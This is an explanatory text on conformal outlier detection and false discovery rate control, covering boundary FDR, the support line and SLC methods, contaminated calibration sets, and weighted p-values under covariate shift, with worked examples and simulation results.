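The boundary FDR is the probability that the last flag on the list, the one with the lowest score, falls on an inlier. As with the ordinary FDR, an empty list counts as no error. *The edge of discovery* (Soloff, Xiang and Fithian, 2022) introduced the idea for ordinary p-values. In some of its simulations, the last discovery from BH at 5% was false more than 30% of the time.

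They justify the measure by weighing the harm of a false flag against the benefit of a true one. Suppose a false flag does nine times as much harm as a true flag does good. A list with nine true flags and one false flag then has no net benefit, so a reviewer with these priorities should not accept an FDR of 10%. The reviewer should instead keep adding flags as long as the next one has less than a 10% chance of being false. The resulting list has a lower FDR, because most of its flags are less likely to be false than the last one added.

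### The support line method

The method of Soloff and colleagues sorts the p-values, as BH does, but chooses the number of flags k that minimises

p₍ₖ₎ − ℓk/m,

where p₍₀₎ = 0 and ℓ is the chosen level. On a plot of the sorted p-values, this is the point where a line of slope ℓ/m touches the plot from below, which gives the method its name. BH uses a line of slope α/m through the origin and takes the last point on or below it. Extending the list by one flag improves the support line's criterion only if the p-value rises by less than ℓ/m, so earlier small p-values can't make up for a large jump.

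The batch of ten inputs used earlier to explain BH shows the difference.

| Flags k | p-value | Criterion for ℓ = 0.1 | Criterion for ℓ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.005 | −0.005 | −0.015 |
| 2 | 0.005 | −0.015 | −0.035 |
| 3 | 0.02 | −0.010 | −0.040 |
| 4 | 0.035 | −0.005 | −0.045 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.030 | −0.020 |

At level 0.1, the support line flags two inputs and BH flags four. At level 0.2, the support line also flags four. Soloff and colleagues advise using a higher level for the support line than for BH, because anyone who accepts an average of 10% false flags must accept a higher risk that the last flag is false.

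For independent p-values that are uniform for inliers, the boundary FDR is exactly π₀ℓ, where π₀ is the share of inliers. The proof varies one inlier's p-value between 0 and 1 and holds the others fixed. The values that make this inlier the last flag have total length ℓ/m, so it is the last flag with probability ℓ/m. Summing over the π₀m inliers gives π₀ℓ. Mostow and Xiang (2026), in *Adaptive procedures for boundary FDR control*, illustrate the result with a simulation with half the null hypotheses true. The support line's last discovery at level 0.4 was false 20% of the time. BH's last discovery at level 0.2 was false more than half the time.

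### Why ties cause trouble

Conformal p-values can take only n + 1 values, which means many inputs may share one. Gao and colleagues show that the support line can then fail badly. Suppose every outlier scores above all the inliers and calibration examples. All the outliers then have the smallest p-value, 1/(n + 1). If an inlier also outscores the whole calibration set, it gets the same p-value. Adding it to the list doesn't raise the p-value, so the method flags it too. It comes last on the list because it has the lowest score of the tied inputs.

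With m₀ inliers in the batch, the chance that at least one of them scores higher than all n calibration examples is m₀/(m₀ + n). In the paper's example, with nine calibration examples, 20 inliers and 20 outliers, this chance is 20/29, or 69%. At level 0.2, the boundary FDR should have been at most 10%.

Larger calibration sets don't help if the batches are equally large. With 1,000 calibration examples and a batch of 900 inliers and 100 perfectly separated outliers, the last flag is an inlier at least 47% of the time, even at level 0.1. The list as a whole is still very good, with only about one false flag on average, but the p-values are too coarse to separate that flag from the rest.

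Gao and colleagues prove that the boundary FDR of the support line at level α is at most

π₀α + m₀/(n + 1).

The extra term is the expected number of inliers that share any one p-value. The corrected method, the support line conformal procedure (SLC), therefore runs the support line at level α − m/(n + 1), which brings the boundary FDR back to at most π₀α. SLC flags nothing if that level isn't positive, so for a batch of 1,000 at α = 0.2, it needs at least 5,000 calibration examples to flag anything.

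A team with fewer calibration examples can use a version called SLC+. It draws s inputs at random from the batch, runs SLC on them alone, and applies the resulting cut-off to the whole batch. The correction is only s/(n + 1). With 1,000 calibration examples and s = 100, subtracting the correction from a target of 0.2 leaves a level of about 0.1. The lowest-scoring flag in the sample is also the lowest-scoring flag in the full batch, so the guarantee carries over.

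The result depends on which inputs the sample contains. Repeating the draw and taking the median number of flags makes the result more stable. However, the proven limit then doubles to 2π₀α, and the proof requires an extra assumption about the scores. Gao and colleagues recommend a sample of about α(n + 1)/5 inputs, and at least 100 if the batch is large enough.

### How the corrected methods perform

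In simulations with 4,000 calibration examples and batches of 2,000, the uncorrected support line's boundary FDR could far exceed its limit. SLC flagged nothing at levels below about 0.5, as its formula implies. SLC+ kept the boundary FDR within the limit and still flagged a reasonable number of inputs. With 12,000 calibration examples and batches of 200, all three methods behaved similarly and came close to the limit.

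On CIFAR-10 at level 0.2, BH consistently flagged more images than SLC+, even with BH's level halved to 0.1. BH's average false discovery proportion at 0.2 was close to the expected 10%, but it was much higher among the images that BH flagged and SLC+ did not.

The boundary guarantee covers the other flags only if a higher score always makes an input more likely to be an outlier. In that case, the last flag is the riskiest, and the boundary FDR is at least as high as the ordinary FDR. Gao and colleagues doubt that real scores meet this condition exactly. If a detector gives very high scores to one odd kind of inlier, a flag near the top of the list may be riskier than the last one.

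Estimating the share of inliers can recover some power. Gao and colleagues prove that an adaptive SLC, which uses Storey's estimate, keeps the boundary FDR at or below α for conformal p-values. The guarantee doesn't extend to every kind of dependence. In Mostow and Xiang's simulations with strongly correlated tests, the support line with Storey's estimate exceeded its limit at λ = 0.5 but worked well at λ = 0.2. *Generalized Boundary FDR Control under Arbitrary Dependence* (2026) proposes a method, Domino, for tests with any kind of dependence.

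## Contaminated calibration data and shifted inliers (from 2019)

All the guarantees so far assume that the calibration examples and the normal inputs seen in use come from the same distribution. In practice, the calibration set may contain a few unnoticed outliers, which mainly reduce power, or the normal inputs may change after the team collects the set, which often causes false flags.

### Outliers hidden in the calibration set

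Suppose a bank calibrates its fraud detector on 999 past payments, 20 of which were frauds the bank had missed. The detector scores every fraud above every legitimate payment. A new legitimate payment has at least 20 calibration scores above it. The bank flags it at the 5% level only if at most 29 of the 979 legitimate calibration payments also score higher. The probability of this is 30/980, or 3.1%. At the 2% level, the bank never flags a legitimate payment.

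The bank also catches less fraud. With a clean calibration set, every new fraud would get the smallest possible p-value. With 20 hidden frauds in the set, the bank flags a new fraud at the 1% level only if it outscores at least 11 of them. If new frauds resemble the old ones, this happens 10 times in 21.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove a general version of this result. Let the calibration set contain n₀ inliers and n₁ outliers, and let H be the expected share of those outliers that score above the cut-off for level t. For a new inlier,

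P(p ≤ t) ≤ t − (H − t) · n₁/(n₀ + 1).

In the bank's case H is 1, and the formula gives 3.1% again. Contamination makes the test stricter whenever H is greater than t, which only requires the detector to do better than guessing at that cut-off.

If hidden outliers score lower than inliers, the false positive rate can exceed t, but not by much. The outliers don't change how many legitimate payments score above a new one, but they do increase the total count that the bank divides by. The rate is therefore at most t(n + 1)/(n₀ + 1), where n is the number of calibration payments and n₀ is the number of those that are legitimate. With 20 frauds among 999 payments, a 5% limit becomes 5.1% at worst.

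Contamination can severely reduce the power of BH, which compares the share of calibration scores above a threshold with the share of test scores above it. Even if the detector separates outliers from inliers perfectly, BH is guaranteed to flag every outlier only if their share of the calibration set is at most about α times their share of the test batch. For example, with α = 0.1 and a batch of 1,000 that includes 50 outliers, a calibration set of 10,000 can contain at most 49 outliers, or about 0.5%.

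### Cleaning with a few labels

Deleting the highest calibration scores to remove outliers also removes some inliers. Suppose a team deletes the top 20 scores from a set of 999 that contained only inliers. New inliers still score that high as often as before, so at the 1% level the true false positive rate becomes 2.9%.

Bashari and colleagues instead have a person label the m calibration examples with the highest scores and delete only the confirmed outliers. Their method, Label-Trim, keeps the unusual inliers needed for a valid comparison. They prove that if m is at most t(n + 1) and any outliers left in the set still tend to score high, the false positive rate is at most about t + 1/(n₀ + 1). At t = 0.02, labelling 50 examples stays within the limit on m only if the calibration set has at least 2,499 examples.

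They tested the method with photographs from CIFAR-10 as inliers and images from six other collections as outliers. The training and calibration sets had the same contamination rate. The table shows averages over the six collections at a target false positive rate of 1%. Power is relative to the power obtained with the uncleaned calibration set.

| Calibration set | False positive rate, 1% contamination | False positive rate, 5% contamination | Relative power, 1% contamination | Relative power, 5% contamination |
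|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncleaned | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All outliers removed | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.17 | 1.96 |
| Highest scores removed without labels | 1.7% | 3.6% | 1.66 | 4.16 |
| 50 highest scores labelled | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.17 | 1.79 |

Removing the highest scores without labels flags far more inliers than the target allows, which is the only reason it seems to give the most power. Labelling 50 examples recovers all the lost power at 1% contamination and most of it at 5%.

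The labels have to go to the most suspicious examples. When the researchers labelled 50 randomly chosen examples and calibrated on the inliers among them, the smallest possible p-value was about 1/50, so the system could never flag anything at the 1% level. On the Shuttle data, with 3% contamination and a 2% target, labelling the 40 to 50 most suspicious examples gave almost the same power as a clean set. Heavier contamination of the training data weakens the detector, so fewer of the hidden outliers rank among the most suspicious examples.

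### Weighting the calibration examples

Suppose a hospital has a clean calibration set of 80 adult scans and 19 children's scans, collected when 80% of its patients were adults. It then opens a children's ward, and half of its new scans are of children. If the old cut-off flags 2% of normal adult scans and 17% of normal children's scans, the overall false positive rate rises from 5% to 9.5%, although the scans in each age group are no less normal than before.

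In 2019 Ryan Tibshirani, Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues showed how to correct conformal prediction for this kind of change, called covariate shift. An inlier is now any input from the new distribution of normal inputs. Each calibration example x gets the weight

w(x) = (density of x among the new inliers) / (density of x among the calibration inliers).

An adult's scan has weight 0.5/0.8 and a child's has 0.5/0.2. Only the ratio matters, so we can use weights of 1 and 4. The weighted p-value of an input x with score s is

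p = [w(x) + total weight of calibration examples with sᵢ ≥ s] / [w(x) + total weight of all calibration examples].

A child's scan might have four calibration scores above its own, three from children and one from an adult. Its ordinary p-value would be 5/100, so the hospital would flag it at the 5% level. Its weighted p-value would be (4 + 13)/(4 + 156) = 17/160, or 0.106, so the hospital would not flag it.

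The guarantee holds for almost the same reason as before. Suppose someone sees the new scan and the 99 calibration scans in one pile without knowing which is new. Without the shift, each of the 100 scans is equally likely to be the new one. After the shift, each child's scan is four times as likely to be new as each adult's. The weighted p-value adds up these chances for all scans that score at least as high as the new one, so an inlier still has p ≤ t with probability at most t.

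The rate is an average over the new mix of patients, so the hospital may still flag children's scans more often than adults'. When known categories explain the whole change, ranking each scan only against others in its category solves both problems and needs no weights. Weighting is more useful for gradual differences, such as those in age or image brightness.

Weights can't correct for inputs that the calibration set lacks. If a new scanner produces images unlike any in the calibration set, the old inliers have zero density at those images, so the images' weights are infinite. As a test input's own weight grows, its p-value approaches 1, so the system can't flag any image from that scanner, normal or not. To calibrate for the new scanner, the hospital has to collect normal scans from it.

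### Why weighting complicates false discovery rate control

High calibration scores raise every ordinary conformal p-value in a batch, which leads to PRDS, the positive dependence that BH relies on. Weighted p-values can also move in opposite directions. Suppose every child's scan in the hospital's calibration set scores higher than every adult's. The table compares the original set with one that happens to include only ten children.

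| New scan | p-value with 80 adults and 19 children | p-value with 89 adults and 10 children |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, scoring between the two groups | 77/157 = 0.49 | 41/130 = 0.32 |
| Child, scoring above every calibration scan | 4/160 = 0.025 | 4/133 = 0.030 |

With fewer children, less weight lies above the adult's score, so the adult's p-value falls. But the total weight also falls, so the child's own weight is a larger share of it and the child's p-value rises. *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2023) constructs a case in which weighted p-values lack PRDS. It finds that PRDS is most likely to fail when the most unusual calibration examples have the largest weights, as they do here.

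Their alternative, weighted conformalized selection, is a weighted version of conditional calibration. When it estimates how many inputs BH will flag, it adds each test input to the calibration set with that input's own weight. If the true weights are used and the inputs are independent, the FDR is at most π₀α, where π₀ is the share of inliers in the batch.

The final step removes some of the candidates, and it can use a separate random number for each candidate, one for the whole batch, or none. Jin and Candès recommend one of the random versions because the deterministic one usually flags too few inputs. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) instead defines weighted e-values and applies e-BH to them, which also controls the FDR. This flags the same inputs as BH when there are no weights, but may flag different ones when there are.

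In Jin and Candès's experiments, plain BH on weighted p-values seemed to work just as well as their own procedure. When they simulated outlier detection with 1,000 calibration examples and 1,000 test inputs, BH kept the FDR within its limit and had nearly the same power. They also used records of 41,188 marketing calls by a bank, treating successful calls as outliers and choosing a test set that overrepresented older and married clients. The two methods disagreed on at most five of about 3,700 test inputs. Jin and Candès proved that BH controls the FDR in the limit of large calibration sets if the weights are bounded, but left open whether it does at finite sizes.

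### How far plain BH can exceed its target

Ryan Lim later settled the question in *Almost Controlled* by proving that the FDR of BH on weighted p-values can exceed its target. In the main counterexample, with 80 calibration examples, eight test inputs and a target of 10%, the FDR is 11.36%. Two separately written programs computed this value in exact fractions, so it has no simulation error.

The example concerns conformal selection, which aims to pick inputs whose unseen outcome passes a threshold. Inputs are of three kinds, with weights of 1, 22 and 137. About 85% of test inputs have weight 22, and nearly all of these are correct picks with almost identical p-values. About a quarter of calibration sets contain no example of the heaviest kind. In those sets, the p-values of the correct picks fall below a BH limit together, which loosens the cut-off. The heaviest test inputs, which are all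 wrong picks, also tend to have p-values that are too small in those sets, so BH is most lenient when false picks are most likely.

A second counterexample applies directly to outlier detection, because both of its test inputs are inliers. With two inputs, BH flags something if either p-value is at most α/2 or both are at most α. If each p-value is exactly uniform, this gives

FDR = α + P(both lie between α/2 and α) − P(both are at most α/2).

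The two probabilities are equal for independent p-values. With the weights 1, 3 and 50, five calibration examples and α = 0.8, two moderate p-values are slightly more likely than two very small ones, and the FDR is 0.8002. This slightly exceeds α, so there can be no general proof that BH controls the FDR at level α.

Lim also limits how large the excess can be. Let B be the largest weight divided by the smallest, and suppose B is at most n. With x = Bm/(nα), κ = B/n and c = 2 + (1 + κ)α/3,

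FDR/α − 1 ≤ κ + 1.612 · √((1 + κ)x) + 2.7726 · c · x.

This doesn't cover the main counterexample, where B is 137 and n is only 80. When x is small, the square root dominates, so halving the bound on the excess takes about four times as much calibration data. If every test input is an inlier, the excess is much smaller and shrinks in proportion to B/n for a fixed batch size.

The bound provides a safe level for BH. Write ε(α′) for the right-hand side at a lower level α′. Running BH at α′ keeps the FDR at or below α if

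α′(1 + ε(α′)) ≤ α.

The team has to solve this for α′ and can't divide α by 1 + ε(α), because ε grows as the level falls. *Almost Controlled* also gives a rule of thumb that replaces the bound on the excess with 0.17√x. The rule covered every worst case in a search over 909 configurations with B/n up to 0.1, but it is unproven. The following levels come from the two formulas for a batch of 100, B = 2 and α = 0.1.

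| Calibration examples | Proven safe level | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | none | 0.0927 |
| 100,000 | 0.0697 | 0.0976 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0919 | 0.0992 |

With 10,000 examples, no positive level satisfies the proven formula. The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which works under any dependence, would still allow a level of 0.019, and weighted conformalized selection allows the full 0.1. The gap between the columns suggests that the proven level is far stricter than necessary, and no configuration in the search had an FDR above 1.52 times its target, even with extreme weights. For a team with moderate weights and a large calibration set, errors in the weights are probably a greater danger than this flaw in BH.

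### Estimated weights

The hospital knew how its mix of patients had changed, but most teams have to estimate the weights. A common method is to train a classifier to distinguish old inliers from new ones. If the two groups are the same size and the classifier gives an input an 80% chance of being new, the input's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

Jin and Candès bound how much errors in these estimates can raise the FDR of their procedure. If the team fits the weights on separate data, the FDR is at most about αγ², where γ is the largest factor by which any weight is too high or too low. Errors of up to 10% raise a 10% limit to 12.1%, and errors of up to a factor of two raise it to about 40%. A team can't calculate γ without knowing the true weights.

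Hennhöfer and Preisach tested two classifiers on eight real data sets. They had created the shift themselves, so they knew the true weights. They trained each classifier on 250 old and 250 new inliers. The table shows the typical distance between the true distribution of new inliers and the distribution implied by the estimated weights, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

| Type of shift | Logistic regression | Random forest |
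|---|---|---|
| Along one feature | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| In the interaction of two features | 0.54 | 0.31 |

Logistic regression works well for the first shift but can't represent the second, and its error there remained about 0.54 when the researchers increased the sample from 100 to 400 per group. Without the true weights, a team can't tell which kind of shift it has. Under the interaction shift, average FDR exceeded the 10% target for 12 of the 24 combinations of data set and detector with weights from logistic regression, and for none with the true weights.

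Ignoring the shift can be worse. Under the strongest shift along one feature, unweighted BH had a median FDR of 24.8% across the same combinations.

### Fewer effective examples

Even correct weights reduce the information in a calibration set, because a few heavy examples dominate the comparison. A common summary is the effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

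The effective sample size for the hospital's 99 scans is 156²/384, or about 63. This figure can mislead because power depends on how much weight the highest-scoring scans carry, which the formula doesn't measure. The smallest possible p-value is 1/157 for an adult's scan and 4/160 for a child's, so at the 1% level the hospital can flag an adult's scan but never a child's.

Hennhöfer and Preisach measured the loss in a simulation with true weights and batches of 1,000 inputs, 50 of them outliers. The old and new inlier distributions overlapped by half. They compared weighted calibration examples from the old distribution with ordinary ones from the new distribution, using weighted conformalized selection for both.

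| Calibration examples | Power, old examples with weights | Power, new examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23.2% | 55.9% |
| 5,000 | 45.4% | 61.0% |

A thousand examples from the new distribution gave more power than 5,000 weighted examples from the old one. Part of this loss of power came from the random step that removes candidates. That step used one random number for the whole batch, so it could discard every candidate at once. With 1,000 weighted examples, the procedure found at least one outlier in 45.6% of batches, compared with 98.4% for new examples.

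Weighting can reduce power even when it isn't needed. In another version of the simulation, the shift affected a feature unrelated to the score, so ordinary p-values would have remained valid. Weighting by the full shift still reduced power to 16.8%. A team should therefore check whether the scores of known normal inputs have changed before correcting for a change in their features.

### Recalibrating on recent data

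Collecting new normal examples avoids the problems of weighting, but someone has to confirm that they are normal. Calibrating on the most recent inputs without this check can let outliers into the calibration data.

Suppose 5% of a system's inputs start to come from a faulty sensor, and these all score higher than any normal input. With the original calibration set, the system flags all of them at the 1% level. The team then recalibrates on the latest 999 inputs, 50 of which come from the faulty sensor. To be flagged, a new faulty input now has to rank in the top ten of 51 faulty inputs (itself and the 50 in the calibration set), so the system flags only about 20% of them. The recalibration looks like a success because the system also stops flagging normal inputs.

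In general, if every recent input joins the calibration set, the level t limits the share of all inputs that the system flags, as it did for the unlabelled ship tracks. The number of alarms then stays about the same however common faults become. A sensor that fails slowly may never cause more alarms than usual, because each recalibration counts the sensor's latest readings as normal.

Leaving flagged inputs out of the calibration set causes the opposite problem. If all inputs are normal and the system flags 1% of them, the next calibration set lacks the most unusual 1%. The new cut-off then flags that 1% plus 1% of the rest, for a total of 1.99%. After ten such rounds with large samples, the false positive rate reaches 10.5%.

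Estimating weights from recent unlabelled inputs can also hide outliers. A classifier that compares old inliers with a batch containing a cluster of outliers tends to give that cluster large weights, as if its members were shifted inliers. If an outlier gets a weight of 20 and 999 calibration examples have an average weight of 1, its p-value can't fall below 20/1019, or about 0.02. Hennhöfer and Preisach note that weights fitted on the batch under test have no guarantee.

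Label-Trim is a reasonable compromise because recent inputs are a contaminated calibration set. A reviewer checks the highest-scoring inputs, removes faulty readings and keeps unusual but acceptable ones, such as normal scans from a new machine. The proof still requires the inliers in that set to match those that arrive later, and the reviewer must be able to recognise faults by looking at the inputs. None of these guarantees covers inputs chosen by an adversary, who can modify an outlier to score like an inlier.
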